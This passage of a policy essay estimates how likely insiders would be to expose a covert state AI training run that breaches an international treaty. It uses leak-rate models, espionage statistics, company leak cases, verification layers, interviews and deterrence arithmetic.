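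The biggest difference from Grimes's cases may be who has to learn the secret. PRISM, Tuskegee and the FBI scandal counted as exposed when the public learned of them. A treaty body or a foreign intelligence service needs only a private tip. A tip is safer for the insider than a newspaper story and avoids the months that journalists may need to check and publish one. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty's technical body would rely primarily on member states for intelligence and could order inspections of suspicious sites. A tip would have to be credible enough to justify an inspection, but it would not have to prove the violation by itself.

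Foreign intelligence services are already interested in the kind of engineers who might know about a covert training run. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A service that has recruited an engineer to steal designs could also ask about secret projects. The employer may not notice such contacts for a long time. According to the US indictment of Google engineer Linwei Ding, he began copying the company's AI trade secrets in May 2022, more than a year and a half before Google found out.

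Nobody knows how likely a private tip would be. At the detected rate of espionage among Americans with security clearances, about one case per million person-years, a group of 500 people would have only a 0.03% chance of producing a tip in six months. But most of those Americans never met a foreign recruiter, whereas intelligence services would concentrate on the few hundred people most likely to know about a covert run.

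### What might keep them silent

A state has more power over insiders than a company or an ordinary agency. It can screen recruits, restrict their travel, watch their communications and threaten prison. It can also limit how much each insider knows, which would leave many with nothing to reveal. Grimes's cases all come from the United States, which has a free press and a Congress that can hold hearings, so they don't show how people behave where a leaker has no newspaper to turn to.

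AI makes monitoring easier. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to find employees who leaked to the press. The tool compares a published story with internal documents and messages, and suggests who could have seen the information. Such a tool works only after a leak has appeared, so it could prevent the first leak only through deterrence, because people who expect to be caught are less likely to speak. It is less useful against a private tip, since the state may never see what the insider passed on.

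*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will go to meet their sources. Police forces have tried using the same tools to predict crime. The article also predicts that AI will weaken the security of electronic communications and fill the world with disinformation. It argues that these changes make human sources more important, because other kinds of information become less trustworthy.

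That conclusion is about the value of a source, and a source can become both more valuable and harder to reach. Disinformation can also slow inspections under a treaty. If anybody can fabricate convincing documents about a secret data center, inspectors have to check more false reports and may take longer to get to a true one. In a run lasting months, a delay of a few weeks uses up much of the time in which a tip would help.

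AI could also replace some of the insiders. If AI agents did most of the coding and research, a project that once needed 500 people might need only 50. At Grimes's highest rate, L over six months would fall from 5.9% to 0.6%. Engineers would still have to build and run the data center, though they might not know what the computers were training. The people who remained would also be the ones the state trusted most, so the average leak rate per person would probably fall too.

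*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists, as a possible remedy, an agreement requiring AI models to refuse to help violate international treaties. This would make agents less useful to anyone relying on a model built under the agreement, but a state able to train its own models could leave out or remove the refusal.

These influences may cancel out. If fear of the technology, safer channels and an offer of asylum make each insider ten times as likely to talk, L rises from 5.9% to 46% for 500 insiders at Grimes's highest rate. If the state also uses AI agents to cut the staff from 500 to 50, L falls back to 5.9%. Nobody has measured either change, so the net effect could be to raise or lower L.

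### Leaks from AI companies

AI companies have trouble keeping secrets, but their leak rate per employee may still be low enough for a covert run to stay hidden for months. The Verge reported in February 2025 that Meta, which then had about 74,000 employees, had dismissed about 20 for sharing confidential information. If those 20 were a typical year's leakers, the rate would be about 270 per million person-years, close to Grimes's rate for the FBI laboratory. For 500 insiders over six months, that rate gives an L of 6.5%.

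The 20 are only the leakers Meta caught, so the true number was probably higher. However, they could leak anything the company wanted to keep private, such as products, internal meetings and plans for layoffs, whereas a covert training run is one secret. If the leaks had been spread evenly over 20 secrets that every employee knew, the rate per secret would have been about 14 per million.

Leaks of business news are a poor guide for other reasons as well. The usual penalty for them is losing a job, and a skilled engineer can easily find another, whereas somebody who reveals a treaty breach may risk prison or death. Reporters contact employees constantly and will print a story about a product on the word of a few people, because little harm is done to readers if it turns out to be wrong. An audience hearing about a treaty breach would be harder to convince, since it knows a false accusation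 could wreck the agreement. Sometimes a company or one of its factions also wants the business news to come out. But few people would feel a moral duty to reveal a product launch, and many could feel a strong one to reveal a breach of a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. So the rate for business leaks could be higher or lower than the rate for a covert run.

A closer comparison is a December 2025 report in The Information, attributed to people with knowledge of the matter, that the Chinese company DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Nvidia chips that US export rules barred from China. The model was still in development, so information about a hidden use of chips came out within the time that would matter to a treaty. But Nvidia answered that it had seen no proof of such an operation and that this kind of smuggling seemed far-fetched. A private company's denial would not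 bind a treaty body, but the episode shows that a report can appear in time and still not settle the matter.

The DeepSeek case cannot be used to estimate a leak rate, because we don't know how many people knew and can't count similar projects that nobody reported. DeepSeek was also evading a foreign government's rules, not hiding a project that its own government had promised not to carry out. The people who spoke about it may have faced much less danger than an insider in a covert state program would.

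### How plans for an AI agreement treat insiders

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. It has a supplement on covert AI projects. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, summarizes its estimate that the two countries would be able to locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because giant data centers are hard to hide and sales records can be used to trace others. By the same estimate, a state that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to develop an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

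The project's own range for China is similar. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project gives this range an 80% probability. The estimate cannot be compared directly with the results of Grimes's model, because it is a quantity of computing power and the model gives a probability of exposure that depends on the number of insiders.

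Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, also give a hardware argument for its safety. They report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects. This argument depends on how many chips a state can hide and how much it can achieve with them, so it would hold even if every insider stayed silent.

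The project's members remain uncertain about their analysis of covert projects. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis and find other ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects.

The limit on chips also helps insiders to expose a project, because a slower project has to stay secret for longer. With 500 insiders and a constant hazard, L over ten years is 2.0% at Grimes's lowest rate and 71% at his highest, compared with 0.1% and 5.9% over six months. In general, if a project needs a fixed amount of computation, C, and has hidden chips that perform K units of computation per year, it takes C/K years. The expected number of leaks is then

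p × N × C/K.

Halving the hidden chips doubles the expected number of leaks if the staff stays the same. If the staff also halves, because fewer chips need fewer technicians, the number of person-years doesn't change and neither does L. The real effect is probably in between, since a research team does not shrink in proportion to its computers. The decade in *Introducing Plan A* is the time needed for a decisive advantage, but a smaller violation, such as one forbidden training run, could take only months.

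Baker and colleagues give insiders a more explicit role. Three of their six layers of verification rely on people, and the other three use security features in the chips or separate devices that monitor them. The idea is that a cheater would have to defeat every layer. If the layers work independently and have chances L₁, L₂ and so on of exposing a violation, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × …

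Suppose, using invented numbers, that whistleblowers would expose a run in 6% of cases, interviews in 20% and intelligence work in 30%. If these three layers were independent, together they would expose it in 47% of cases (1 − 0.94 × 0.80 × 0.70). They would not be independent, because a state that kept its insiders loyal, frightened and isolated would weaken all three at once. The layers that monitor hardware fail for different reasons, so they add more to the combined chance of exposure than another way of questioning the same people would.

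*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes that international inspectors interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees for the staff's safety. Unlike a whistleblower program, interviews do not rely on somebody coming forward, so their success depends more on how many are held than on how many months pass. If each interview with an insider had a 10% chance of revealing the project, 20 independent interviews would reveal it 88% of the time. But inspectors would struggle to find 20 insiders to question if they did not know that the project existed.

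*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that intelligence agencies begin by identifying the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research, much as they have searched for secret weapons programs. It also recommends research into lie detection, for use in conversations with high-risk researchers and with officials who would probably know about a covert project. False alarms would be a serious problem, because if a test wrongly flagged 5% of truthful people, questioning 20 people who knew nothing would produce at least one alarm 64% of the time.

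A 2025 report from Oxford led by Ben Harack, *Verification for International AI Governance*, appears alongside the work of Baker and colleagues in Beri's case for an international whistleblower program. The argument there is about deterrence: a state is less likely to cheat if it expects somebody to reveal it. Deterrence can work at a much lower exposure probability than an inspector would want. Suppose a state gains G from a successful violation and loses C if the violation comes out. Cheating pays only if (1 − L) × G is greater than L × C, so it stops paying when L reaches

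G/(G + C).

If the loss from exposure would be nine times the gain from success, a 10% chance of exposure is enough to deter a government. At the 5.9% chance the table gives for 500 insiders, the loss would have to be about 16 times the gain. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a lasting advantage over its rivals might value the gain so highly that no penalty would be large enough. Deterrence also depends on what the government believes the leak rate to be, so leaders who trust their staff completely will not be deterred, even if they are wrong.

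An inspector also has to judge how much the absence of a leak should lower suspicion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state is carrying out a covert run, and six months pass without a credible leak. By Bayes's rule, that probability falls only to 9.5% if a covert run had a 6% chance of producing a credible leak in that time, and to 5.3% if the chance was 50%. For it to fall to 1%, the chance of a leak would have to be about 91%. With 500 insiders, that would require a leak rate of about 1% per person per year, 39 times the highest rate that Grimes found.
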